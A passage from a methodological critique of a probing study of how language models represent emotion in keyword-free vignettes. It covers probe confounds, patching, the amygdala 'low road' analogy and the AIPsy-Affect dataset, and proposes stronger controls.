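| Llama 1B Instruct | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama 1B base | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
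| Llama 8B base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 9B Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 9B base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Keeman gives 13 in one place and 12 in another for the attention layers of Llama 1B Instruct. Replacing a layer's output with random noise instead of zeros gave the same pattern with higher counts.

Keeman concludes that a small model needs almost all its layers to classify a scene that contains no emotion words, and that a word like "furious" lets it skip most of this processing. The larger models seem redundant enough to lose any one layer without much damage.

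Keeman also measured which tokens the final colon attended to. The highest weights were on the marker that opens the text, punctuation, the words "joy" and "sadness" from the worked examples, and the word "emotions" in the prompt. This ranking was the same for both sets of texts, so Keeman concludes that the difference between them is in what the residual stream contains, not in where the model attends. But a finer comparison of attention to emotion words showed differences between the two sets, mainly in the middle and later layers.

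### Patching between texts

For activation patching, Keeman copied the activations at the final colon and counted a patch as successful if the model's answer shifted towards the emotion of the source text. The paper tabulates results for Llama 1B Instruct, Llama 8B Instruct and Gemma 9B base.

Patching at the best layer succeeded 75–87.5% of the time when both texts were keyword-rich and 44.6–62.5% of the time when both were vignettes. Keeman compares these rates with a chance level of 12.5%. The rates and their confidence intervals are consistent with a sample of 56 pairs, the number of ways to pick a source and a different target from eight emotions.

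Keeman then copied activations from keyword-rich texts into the models' runs on the vignettes. When both texts had the same emotion, this succeeded in seven of eight pairs at the best layer in all three models. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 98%. When the emotions differed, as when rage was copied into grief, it succeeded in all 17 pairs in all three models, with an interval from 82% to 100%.

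Patching worked better when the emotions differed, which is odd. Keeman's explanation is that the patch carries only a general signal that the text is emotionally significant, which helps the model work out the vignette's own emotion. This explanation holds only if success means a correct answer about the vignette. But the stated definition of success is a shift towards the source emotion, and in that case the patch would have carried the specific emotion.

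### Do the texts group by emotion?

A probe can pick out an emotion even if emotion accounts for little of the difference between texts. To see what mattered most, Keeman pooled the vignettes and the keyword-rich texts and compared two ways of grouping them: by emotion, and by which set they came from. The measure was the silhouette score, which for each text is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the text's average distance to others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

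In four of the six models, the texts grouped more by set than by emotion. In Gemma 9B Instruct, for example, the score was 0.133 for set and 0.038 for emotion. By this measure, a grief vignette in these models was closer to a rage vignette than to a keyword-rich text about grief. Emotion scored higher than set in Llama 8B Instruct (0.091 and 0.066) and Gemma 9B base (0.089 and 0.072). All twelve scores were below 0.14, so neither grouping was strong in any model.

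Llama 8B Instruct also stood out in a comparison of cosine similarities between the two sets. Texts with the same emotion had an average similarity of 0.887, compared with 0.780 for texts with different emotions. In the other models Keeman tabulates, the two averages were within 0.015 of each other. Because the gap in the Llama 8B base model was about 0.01 or less, Keeman suggests that instruction training reorganises emotional information the base model already has. But of the two Gemma models, the base version grouped texts by emotion better, so Keeman thinks the effect may depend on the model family.

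Each emotion's vignettes covered three topics, which allowed a more direct test of whether the models represent emotion or topic. If a model represents grief, its representations of vignettes about bereavement and a ruined career should be more similar to each other than either is to its representation of a rage vignette on a related topic. Keeman ran this test for eight emotions in six models, and none of the 48 results was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

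The two strongest results were both for grief, with p-values of 0.006 in Llama 8B Instruct and 0.004 in Gemma 9B base before correction and 0.144 in both after it. Keeman treats them as a hint worth following up. He estimates that the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting a real difference of the size found for most emotions. A better test would need about 12 vignettes per topic instead of four. So the experiment neither confirmed nor ruled out that the models group these situations by emotion across topics.

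### Affect reception and emotion categorisation

From these results, Keeman proposes that language models process emotion through two separate mechanisms. Affect reception happens in the early layers, doesn't need emotion words and is already near-perfect in models with 1 billion parameters. Emotion categorisation, which identifies the specific emotion, happens in the middle and later layers, benefits from emotion words and improves with scale.

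The main evidence is that removing emotion words made the probes worse at classifying emotions but not at detecting them. The probes classified emotions almost perfectly on keyword-rich texts and detected emotion equally well in the vignettes. The gap between detection and classification appeared only on the vignettes, which is why Keeman thinks earlier studies could not have revealed it. The patching result also supports the case if the patches did carry significance without a specific emotion. Keeman suggests there may be a third component that organises emotions across different kinds of text, but considers the evidence from the silhouette scores and similarities too weak to establish it.

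On this view, emotion words are shortcuts for classifying an emotion, but a model can classify it without them. Keeman concludes that the experiments have "falsified" the hypothesis that emotion circuits only detect keywords, and that affect reception is a computation on meaning, not a by-product of word statistics. The second conclusion is much stronger than the first and harder to support, because the vignettes still contain words associated with the emotions.

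Keeman sees a practical use for the findings in crisis chatbots. Someone in distress may convey their feelings without naming them, and Keeman argues that even a 1B model would detect the emotional significance of such a message. The study did not test any real messages of this kind.

### The analogy with a fast route to the amygdala

Neuroscientists call the fast pathway behind Keeman's analogy the "low road". In their theory, it runs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, directly to the amygdala, which helps detect threats. The slower "high road" goes through the cortex. Keeman defends the analogy by arguing that detecting significance is a simpler computation than identifying an emotion, so detection should come first and depend less on surface features.

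The low road is well established in rodents. Researchers found it in animals that had learned to fear a sound, and it can support some of this learning without the auditory cortex. *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala* describes how researchers then looked for a visual equivalent in people, partly to explain why some people with a damaged visual cortex still react to emotional images they cannot consciously see.

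Researchers have disputed for years whether humans have such a route. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, found no evidence of a working subcortical route for vision in primates. The pulvinar, the part of the thalamus on the proposed route, responds to images after 60–80 milliseconds in monkeys, no sooner than the first areas of the visual cortex. The earliest responses from single neurons in the human amygdala generally came around 200 milliseconds. A patient with complete damage to the amygdala detected fearful faces at normal speed. Cauchoix and Crouzet (2013), in *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*, reached a similar conclusion. They cite recordings in which neurons at the top of the visual pathway responded after 90–140 milliseconds and neurons in the amygdala of the same monkeys responded after 110–200.

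Later studies have found more support for the low road. *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* (2016) used electrodes inside the human amygdala and found responses to fearful faces from 74 milliseconds, well before the visual cortex responded to fear. Happy and neutral faces produced no such response. In *Rapid processing of invisible fearful faces in the human amygdala*, Fang and Wang found an amygdala response from 88 milliseconds when viewers could not consciously see the faces.

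In most earlier studies of monkeys, the connection to the amygdala was traced from the medial pulvinar, which does not get input from the midbrain layers that the eye feeds directly. Baldwin, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A conserved pulvinar projection to the amygdala revealed in macaque monkeys*, injected tracers into the amygdalas of macaques and found a second connection from the inferior pulvinar, which does get that input. This is a plausible path for fast visual signals, although tracers cannot show what the path is for.

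Kosteletou-Kassotaki, Cinca-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *A Direct Auditory Subcortical Route to the Amygdala Associated with Fear*, used brain scans of 200 people to reconstruct an auditory tract to the amygdala that resembles the one in rodents. It was denser in people who reported more fear. Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki and colleagues (2026), in *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*, then taught participants to associate certain voices with an unpleasant noise. When a voice fluctuated rapidly in loudness, an early brain response (at about 50 milliseconds) grew during the training. But it grew just as much for voices that never preceded the noise, so it wasn't specific to the threat. In a separate group, people with a stronger tract on the right side of the brain had larger amygdala responses to the rapidly fluctuating threatening voices.

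A fast route in humans is more plausible now than it was in 2010, but the evidence is for coarse signals such as fearful faces and alarming sounds. None of the amygdala responses was nearly as fast as the 12 milliseconds in Keeman's account. Photographs of arousing scenes, which are closer to Keeman's vignettes than fearful faces are, did not trigger the fast response in the 2016 recordings. A person also has to read the kitchen-table scene to understand it, and reading requires the cortex.

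The low road and the high road are also parallel routes, and the low road is fast because it bypasses the cortex. But a transformer's layers run in sequence, so early detection and later classification could be two stages of one process.

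## What a perfect detection score shows and what it does not

An AUROC of 1.000 means that the probe scored every emotional vignette above every neutral text it was tested against. Keeman concludes that the models detect emotional significance, but the score shows only that the activations reliably differ between the two groups of texts, which differ in more than emotion. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published critique of the study, but researchers have found the same weaknesses in probing studies on other subjects, sometimes in their own.

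### More dimensions than texts

A probe that separates the texts it was trained on shows almost nothing. Keeman had 192 texts, and each gave at least 2,048 numbers per layer. To reproduce any labelling of the texts exactly, a probe needs weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w\cdot h_i + b = y_i \qquad (i = 1,\dots,192)$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector of text $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, 1 or −1. That is 192 equations with 2,049 unknowns, so a solution almost always exists, whatever the labels are. A probe could separate texts with an odd number of letters from texts with an even number just as perfectly.

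This objection does not apply to Keeman's scores, because they come from texts outside the training folds. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, the AUROC for 96 emotional and 96 neutral texts would be about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so luck does not explain a score of 0.999.

However, testing on held-out texts doesn't help if the same irrelevant difference runs through every fold. If all the emotional vignettes were in the past tense and all the neutral texts in the present, a probe for tense would also score 1.000. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) had a language model split short biographies into separate claims. The biographies came in two versions, one vague and one with an altered year, and each version had its own instruction. A probe trained to tell which version a claim came from scored 1.00 at every layer, even though Yen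 kept all claims about the same person in one fold.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found a similar problem in a set of 400 prompts that researchers use to study whether models recognise tests. One class consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, so words like "choice" distinguished the two. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when the labels were shuffled.

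Keeman reports no such classifier for the vignettes. The word lists were used only to check whether the vignettes contained emotion words, not whether their vocabulary as a whole marks them as emotional. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors can pass keyword-free controls of this kind.

### Pairs, topics and authors

Cross-validation can also mislead if closely related texts end up in different folds. Keeman stratified the folds so that each had the same mix of labels, but does not mention keeping related texts in the same fold.

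If a vignette is in the test fold and its matched neutral text is in the training folds, the probe has learned from a similar text with the opposite label, which tends to lower its score. In Yen's study, splitting pairs this way reduced accuracy at one layer to 24.4%, well below chance, and keeping them together raised it to 56%.

The effect can also go the other way. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether probes could tell which of two replies a person had preferred. In the first version, a probe that compared the two replies was right 84.5% of the time, but its test examples were derived from pairs it had trained on. The corrected figure is 61.5%. For a probe that judged each reply separately, the figure rose from 21.75% to 54.9%. Kirin withdrew the original results.

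Keeman's detection probe judged each text separately, so splitting the pairs probably made a perfect score harder to reach, not easier.

Similar texts with the same label are more of a concern. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, a 2026 paper on synthetic dishonesty, probes scored close to 1.0 even when the two groups had no relevant differences, because the training and test folds shared identical or nearly identical activation vectors.

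Each emotion has four different vignettes for each of its topics. With five random folds, when one of the four is tested, an average of 2.4 of the other three are in the training data. A probe could then identify the topic instead of the emotion. This affects the eight-way scores more than the detection scores, because a vignette about bereavement is probably labelled as grief.

A better test would hold out whole topics. For example, the probe could be trained on grief over ruined careers and failed relationships, then tested on bereavement. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) applies the same idea to single words. Its probes had scored 1.000 on a grammatical property, but they could have memorised which verbs went with which answer, so the paper tested them on verbs that were not in the training data. Doing the same for the vignettes would mean keeping every text that contains "urn" in the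 same fold.

Researchers can also group texts by author. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares human and machine writing, keeps each author's texts in the same fold as the machine-written texts matched to them. The vignettes can't be split this way because Keeman wrote all of them and all the neutral texts. A probe therefore can't separate the two groups by author, but it might separate them by how Keeman writes when a text is supposed to be emotional. For example, a probe that detected only short sentences would correctly classify one pair that Keeman wrote for the successor dataset, AIPsy-Affect. The rage vignette ends with three short sentences about a man picking up and putting down a phone, and the neutral version ends with one long sentence about a phone and a spreadsheet.

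Probes often do worse on texts from sources they were not trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to grade the writing of language learners. The probes beat a simple baseline by 0.141 on a measure of agreement with the grades when the essays came from the same collections as the training essays. Their lead fell to 0.043 on essays from other collections, apparently because they had learned the topics and languages of the training essays.

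### People, conflict and stakes

The 24 vivid controls are good evidence that the probe in Llama 1B Instruct wasn't simply detecting vivid writing. But Keeman left human stakes and relationships out of these controls, so a probe that detected conflict between people, or someone having something to lose, would also give them low scores.

The presence of people alone is unlikely to explain the perfect score. Keeman kept the original texts as part of AIPsy-Affect, where each neutral text has the same characters, objects and setting as its emotional counterpart. If the original neutral texts were built the same way, a probe that detects people would respond to both the neutral and the emotional texts.

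Stakes are harder to rule out, because Keeman says he made neutral texts by replacing stakes, violation, threat, loss and moral transgression with routine events. He also concedes that a probe that fires on an admiration vignette but not on its neutral counterpart could be detecting "salience or interest".

One could reply that affect reception just means detecting stakes. In appraisal theories, an emotion depends on judging that an event matters to one's goals, and Keeman describes affect reception as determining whether something is significant. This seems to me a fair reading of the term, but it reduces the result to the more modest claim that the models detect that something matters to someone.

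Ordinary texts, such as a life-insurance policy or a description of a contract dispute, can deal with death or high-stakes conflict without being emotional. Keeman tested no texts of this kind.

His defence of the vignettes is also partly circular. No independent readers rated them, and one of his reasons for trusting them is that the probes detected them almost perfectly. But he also uses the vignettes as evidence that the probes detect emotion. Ratings from other people would provide a check on the vignettes that doesn't depend on the probes.

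The comparison between 0.999 for the emotional vignettes and 0.04 for the vivid controls is also less impressive than it looks. The probe had trained on those emotional vignettes, and with 2,048 dimensions it could have fitted them whatever they contained. The low score on the controls is informative because those 24 texts were new to the probe, but Keeman included no new emotional texts alongside them.

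### What one attention layer can do

Keeman treats early detection as a sign of a fast, separate mechanism. A word-list account predicts early detection as well. Leaving out normalisation and position information, the output of one attention head at the final colon is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,W x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the starting vector of token $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the attention it receives, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. If the head attends equally to all $T$ tokens, a probe with weights $p$ computes

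$$p\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}W x_t=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s(x_t), \qquad s(x_t)=p\cdot W x_t$$

This gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores, just as a weighted word list would. A single attention layer is enough to do this, and the detection scores reached their maximum only at layers 3 to 6.

The best evidence against a simple word list is the drop in the vivid controls' mean score, from 0.32 at the first layer Keeman read to 0.04 at layer 10. If later layers merely passed on the same average, probes there should keep making the same mistakes. Processing between those layers evidently helps distinguish a description of a salt flat from one of a bereavement.

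The improvement by layer 10 need not depend on word order, though. An MLP could respond to a combination of family words and loss words anywhere in the text. Later layers may also carry richer associations for each word. Because Keeman fitted a new probe at each layer, part of the fall might also reflect more confident probes. Scrambling the words in the vivid controls and the vignettes would test whether order matters. If layer 10 still separated them, word order would not explain the improvement.

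### Why the gap does not prove two mechanisms

Keeman calls the gap between detection and classification on the vignettes his central finding. But his tables give no detection score for the keyword-rich texts, and a perfect score can hide a large loss.

Suppose that a probe's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and means $d$ apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

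where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $d$ be 8 for emotional against neutral texts and 4.5 for one emotion against the others. Now suppose that removing the emotion words shrinks both distances by the same 37.5%:

| Task | Distance before | AUROC before | Distance after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral | 8 | 1.000 | 5 | 1.000 |
| One emotion against the others | 4.5 | 0.999 | 2.8 | 0.977 |

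Detection and classification lost the same share of their signal, but only classification seems impaired. The numbers are invented, but they resemble the results for the larger models. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks is enough to produce this pattern.

The eight-way probes also had less training data. Each emotion had only 12 vignettes, so a probe trained on about ten examples per emotion, while a detection probe trained on about 77 emotional texts. The smaller amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since ten keyword-rich texts per emotion were enough for near-perfect scores, but it would make a weaker signal harder to learn.

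The statistics on the gap also call for some caution. One of the 95% confidence intervals for the eight-way scores extends to 1.003, above the maximum possible AUROC of 1. The effect sizes reach 8.42 standard deviations, as one would expect when scores near the ceiling barely vary between folds.

Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, reports from ongoing work that detection and classification occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. If so, researchers could remove each direction in turn and test whether the other ability survives. If each removal damaged only the corresponding ability, that would be much stronger evidence for two mechanisms than a gap between two scores.

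Perpendicular directions alone would not settle it. Let $m_e$ be the mean activation for emotion $e$, $\bar m$ the mean over all eight emotions, and $m_0$ the mean for neutral texts. A simple detection direction is $\bar m-m_0$, and a simple direction for one emotion is $m_e-\bar m$. Then

$$\sum_{e}(\bar m-m_0)\cdot(m_e-\bar m)=(\bar m-m_0)\cdot\sum_{e}(m_e-\bar m)=0$$

The dot products therefore average zero for any data. Individual emotions could still align with the detection direction, so the result would be informative only if each emotion were close to perpendicular to it and the directions came from a method that doesn't force the average to zero.

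The angle between two directions can also vary by model. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that the directions for two aspects of empathy were almost perpendicular in Llama but substantially opposed in Gemma. It treats the angle as descriptive only.

### The right chance level

Keeman treats 12.5% as the chance level for the eight-way AUROCs instead of 0.5, which makes middling scores look better than they are. The lowest transfer score, 0.809, is 78% of the way from 0.125 to a perfect score, but only 62% of the way from 0.5. The choice of chance level matters little for scores above 0.98.

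Choosing the best layer slightly raises the score expected by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict whether models answered medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. Keeman also reports scores from the best layer, but an effect of this size could not explain them.

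Scores for probes that transfer from one dataset to another also need to be compared with scores for random directions, which contain no information about the question. Yen measured how well random directions separated 108 claims of one kind from 62 of another. At the last layer, 95% of the AUROCs fell between 0.09 and 0.91. Averaging over eight emotions should narrow that range, but Keeman gives no random-direction results for the transfer between keyword-rich texts and vignettes.

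### What the patches transferred

Keeman defines a successful patch as one that causes a shift towards the source emotion. This definition conflicts with his view that the 17 successful patches between different emotions carried only general significance.

The chance level of 12.5% is right only if a patch counts as successful when the model's top answer becomes the source emotion. By that definition, the result is strong evidence that patches carry a specific emotion, which is the opposite of Keeman's conclusion. If any increase in the probability of the source emotion counts as success, chance is closer to 50%. If success means the right answer for the vignette, the result should be compared with the model's accuracy without a patch. The code Keeman released with the paper should show which definition he used.

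A transfer of the specific emotion would be unsurprising, because the copied activations may already contain a nearly finished answer. The patch replaced the residual stream at the final colon, where the model forms its answer, and in Llama 8B Instruct the best layer was 26 of 32. To test for general significance, one could also patch from neutral texts and record the probabilities of both emotions. If patches carry only general significance, a patch from a rage text should make the model more likely to answer "grief", and a patch from a neutral text should not.

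### One prompt

Keeman's prompt asks for an emotion even without its worked examples. The models may detect emotional significance because the prompt tells them to look for it.

Noël shows how much a prompt can matter. He studied directions that are supposed to measure whether a model recognises an evaluation. He wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present the same task as ordinary use, then built a direction from each of the 36 combinations.

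Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.375.

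Noël used differences of means without fitting them to the test set, so these numbers don't directly apply to Keeman's trained probes. But the numbers do make single-prompt comparisons between models look fragile. Keeman's claim that larger models depend less on emotion words is based on one prompt, three model sizes and two model families.

### From 24 texts to a crisis chatbot

The vivid controls produced no false alarms in 24 texts, which is compatible with a fairly high false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 24 independent texts is $(1-p)^{24}$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

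$$p = 1-0.05^{1/24}\approx 0.117$$

The false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12%. Bringing that bound below 1% would take 299 texts without a false alarm. Even the 12% assumes that the 24 texts are a random sample of the texts a detector will be used on, and none of them involves human stakes.

Small false-alarm rates matter when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the messages that need attention, raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, and 1% of all messages need attention. Among 10,000 messages, it catches 99 of the 100 that qualify and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. The share of alarms that are right is

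$$\frac{99}{99+495}\approx 0.167$$

Only about 17% of the alarms are right. If the false-alarm rate were 12%, which the vivid controls can't rule out, about 8% would be right. For 90% of alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, and showing that would take roughly 2,700 texts without a false alarm.

Keeman describes affect reception as a robust "safety net" for crisis lines and content moderation, and says it has near-perfect reliability. One correct alarm in six is not near-perfect, though it might be acceptable if people review each alarm and a missed crisis is much worse than a wasted review.

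On a crisis line, most messages are probably emotional, so a detector of emotional significance would flag nearly everyone without distinguishing those in danger. The vignettes are also third-person stories, whereas people in distress usually write about themselves.

A deployed detector also needs a threshold, which AUROC does not provide. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts. On prompts from the same collection as the training data, the probes clearly beat a classifier given only the text. Their advantage shrank on prompts by other authors, and at the default threshold they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A crisis detector could similarly flag a message such as "this deadline is killing me".

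### Controls that would make a high score informative

Most of the remedies are cheap, and researchers already use several of them in other areas.

- Train a word-count classifier and a classifier on averaged word vectors on the same folds as the probe. The evidence for anything beyond vocabulary is the probe's lead over them, not its own score.
- Keep matched texts together and hold out whole topics. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers a good model: it builds its neutral sentences from the same 340 contexts as the others, and no context appears in both training and test folds. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests its error probes on types of error that they have not seen.
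- Test the finished probe on emotional and neutral texts by other writers, with independent readers rating both.
- Add neutral texts with people, conflict and high stakes, such as contract disputes and insurance policies. Include quiet emotional scenes in which little is at stake.
- Scramble the word order, and rearrange the same words to change the emotion.
- Repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, and compare transfer scores with those of random directions.
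- Use several prompts, including some that don't ask about emotion, and report each result. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs at least nine.
- Make detection harder, for example with milder emotions, until the score falls below its ceiling. Only then can researchers tell whether removing emotion words affects detection less than classification.
- Fix the threshold in advance and count false alarms on at least several hundred new texts, drawn from the setting in which someone means to use the detector.

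## A larger set of matched vignettes, AIPsy-Affect

In April 2026, Keeman released AIPsy-Affect, a public set of 480 English texts for studying how models process emotion. It covers the same eight emotions as the earlier test, with six topics per emotion instead of three.

| Part | Texts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional vignettes | 192 | Strong emotions, with no emotion words |
| Matched neutrals | 192 | One per vignette, with the same characters, setting and length but routine events |
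| Moderate vignettes | 48 | Milder emotions, on three of the six topics |
| Vivid neutral texts | 48 | Rich detail without emotional content |

Keeman describes the set as four times the size of the earlier one, but that figure includes the neutral texts in the new set and not those in the old one. The number of emotional vignettes only doubled, from 96 to 192. That is an average of four per topic, still far fewer than the 12 or so that Keeman thought the test across topics needed. With the extra topics, though, researchers can now train a probe on five grief topics and test it on the sixth.

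### What a matched pair leaves in place

In the rage vignette that ends with a man and his phone, someone has emptied a college fund. The fund is a routine matter in the matched neutral vignette.

Neither text names an emotion, but their vocabulary differs. The rage version contains "zero balance", while the neutral version uses words from household administration, such as "spreadsheet". "Zero" and "balance" are unemotional on their own, but a reader who saw "college", "fund", "zero" and "balance" in a shuffled list could probably guess that something had gone wrong. A more closely matched pair would differ only in the balance.

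The pairs are still useful, because they let researchers subtract much of what a topic contributes. If $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for a vignette and $h_i^{-}$ the activation for its neutral partner, the average difference is

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{192}\sum_{i=1}^{192}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

Both texts have the same characters and setting, so these largely cancel. The differences remain, including the emotional meaning, the associated vocabulary and any habits Keeman has when writing emotional scenes.

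Keeman guarantees that a representation that separates a vignette from its partner cannot be relying on emotion words. This is true if no emotion words were left in the vignettes, but it rules out only the explanation based on emotion words.

### Two word lists

Keeman checked the texts with three existing tools. VADER uses a list of words with positive or negative scores and a few added rules to give each text a single sentiment score. The NRC emotion lexicon lists words that people associate with particular emotions. The third tool is a trained classifier.

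VADER's scores for the vignettes and the neutral texts differed, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure its size. If Keeman used the same unpaired test here as for the classifier, the result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69.

Keeman attributes the difference to situational words rather than emotion words. VADER's median scores also ran opposite to the emotion's pleasantness or unpleasantness for six of the eight emotions, so it wasn't detecting the emotions.

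This is a reasonable answer to the emotion-word account. But the associated-vocabulary account predicts a difference in situational words, and such a difference is hard to reconcile with Keeman's conclusion that the emotion is in the situation and "not in the vocabulary". VADER, which mostly adds up word scores, also produces a crude version of Keeman's main pattern, since its scores differ between the two groups of texts but don't identify which emotion a vignette conveys.

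Keeman warns that VADER scores are not matched between the two groups, but argues that this doesn't affect studies of a model's activations. The mismatch matters, though, if the question is whether those activations track vocabulary. A simple check is to test a probe only on pairs whose VADER scores are nearly equal.

The vignettes and the neutral texts barely differed on the NRC lexicon, and the vignettes contained fewer of its emotion-related words. This result is more informative than Keeman's earlier keyword check. Because the lexicon includes words that people merely associate with an emotion, the result is some evidence against a simple form of the associated-vocabulary account.

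It doesn't rule out subtler word cues. A probe trained on these texts could learn that "spreadsheet" tends to mark a neutral text, though no general emotion lexicon would list the word. Keeman's three checks did not include a word-based classifier trained on the texts themselves. Barenholtz has released a script that runs averaged word vectors on any labelled set of texts, so adding this check would take little work.

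### The classifier's 5.2%

The classifier is a small transformer that assigns probabilities to seven labels. On average, it gave the vignettes a 0.439 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.236 for the neutral texts. The test statistic Keeman reports can be converted to an AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{U}{n_1n_2}=\frac{27{,}032}{192\times192}\approx0.733$$

A randomly chosen vignette therefore scored above a randomly chosen neutral text about 73% of the time. Keeman's statistic for the comparison within pairs implies that the vignette scored higher than its matched neutral text in at least 139 of the 192 pairs.

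An AUROC of 0.73 is far below the near-perfect scores of the probes in the earlier test, but it is better evidence in one respect, because the classifier was not trained on Keeman's texts. It must therefore have picked up something that also marks emotion in other people's writing, though this could still be vocabulary associated with emotion.

The classifier was much worse at naming the emotion. Its top label was right for 10 of the 192 vignettes (5.2%), below the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven labels. On the 80 keyword-rich texts from the earlier test, it was right 82.5% of the time. Keeman concludes that a model that uses context can detect that an emotion is present but cannot identify it from the situation alone.

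This conclusion is too strong. On the earlier vignettes, Keeman's own probes distinguished the eight emotions with AUROCs of 0.933 or more, so the information was available in the models' activations. He presents the classifier result as reproducing the earlier pattern, but a small drop in AUROC is very different from a classifier that nearly always gives the wrong label.

The classifier's labels are part of the problem. Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, its model card, lists seven: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Six of Keeman's emotions have an obvious counterpart among these, but admiration and vigilance do not.

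The missing labels cannot explain most of the failure, though. The classifier scored 82.5% on the keyword-rich texts, but it could have scored at most 75% if every text about admiration or vigilance had been marked wrong. Keeman must therefore have accepted some other label, perhaps "joy", for at least some of those texts. Even if the classifier had no way to get any of the 48 new admiration and vigilance vignettes right, its 10 correct answers would be only 6.9% of the remaining 144.

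The neutral label probably matters more, because it was always a wrong answer and was probably the classifier's top label for many vignettes. If the probability of being emotional is whatever the classifier did not assign to "neutral", then "neutral" received an average of 0.561 on the vignettes. Among the emotion labels, the classifier put most of its probability on disgust for most of the target emotions. If it had answered "disgust" every time, it would have been right about all 24 loathing vignettes and scored 12.5%. But it gave only 10 correct answers in total, so it must have missed at least 14 of the loathing vignettes.

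So the classifier may have scored below chance just because it tended to label these texts neutral, and its outputs could still contain information about the emotion. A fairer test would ignore the neutral label and calculate an AUROC for each of the six shared emotions, which would also be easier to compare with the probe results.

The classifier's training data may explain its results on the vignettes. Keeman says it was trained on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, but the model card lists that as one of six datasets. The others include tweets, students' accounts of their own emotions and lines from television dialogue. In much of this material people express their own feelings, whereas Keeman's vignettes are third-person stories that avoid such statements. Even on held-out texts from its own datasets, the classifier was right only 66% of the time.

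### Another test without emotion words

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) reports a similar failure with different texts and classifiers. Its dataset, CHIARO, has 1,000 sentences in which the same event gives one person a positive emotion and another a negative one. In one, Maya wins a raffle and takes the prize while the runner-up, Lena, argues with the staff. A language model wrote the sentences without using about 70 banned words and phrases, which included emotion words and descriptions such as "tight jaw".

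Four ready-made emotion classifiers scored between 11.8 and 29.0 out of 100 on CHIARO, measured by F1 averaged over the emotions. The best of them had scored 79.6 on the Reddit comments it was built for. The three conventional classifiers could not choose "neutral" on CHIARO, so choosing that label cannot fully explain such failures.

Bommana and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to work out which person feels what. That seems doubtful because of how they scored the classifiers. Each scene has exactly one person with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion, and they considered only the five positive emotions for the first person and the five negative emotions for the second. A conventional classifier therefore only had to find the best positive label and the best negative label for the whole sentence. The absence of emotion words and the unfamiliar style of writing look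 like better explanations.

Bommana and colleagues found that a transformer could still learn the emotions. After training on 1,600 examples made from CHIARO, it got 69.5% of unseen sentences right. GPT-5.5, a larger general-purpose model, reached an F1 score of 67.3 without such training. A ready-made classifier can therefore fail on keyword-free text because it learned from the wrong kind of examples, even though the emotion can be inferred from the text. Keeman's 5.2% could easily have the same cause.

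### What the new set repairs

AIPsy-Affect makes several tests from the earlier study more demanding. For example, it has 48 vivid neutral texts, twice as many as before, for checking whether a probe just detects detailed writing. If a probe gave no false alarms on 48 independent texts, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about 6%, compared with about 12% for 24 texts.

Detection scores could fall below their ceiling on the moderate vignettes. The classifier gave these an average emotional probability of 0.287, compared with 0.236 for the neutral texts and 0.439 for the strong vignettes. But the moderate vignettes have no matched neutrals and cover only half the topics. Researchers should compare them with strong vignettes on the same topics, or a difference between topics could be mistaken for a difference in intensity.

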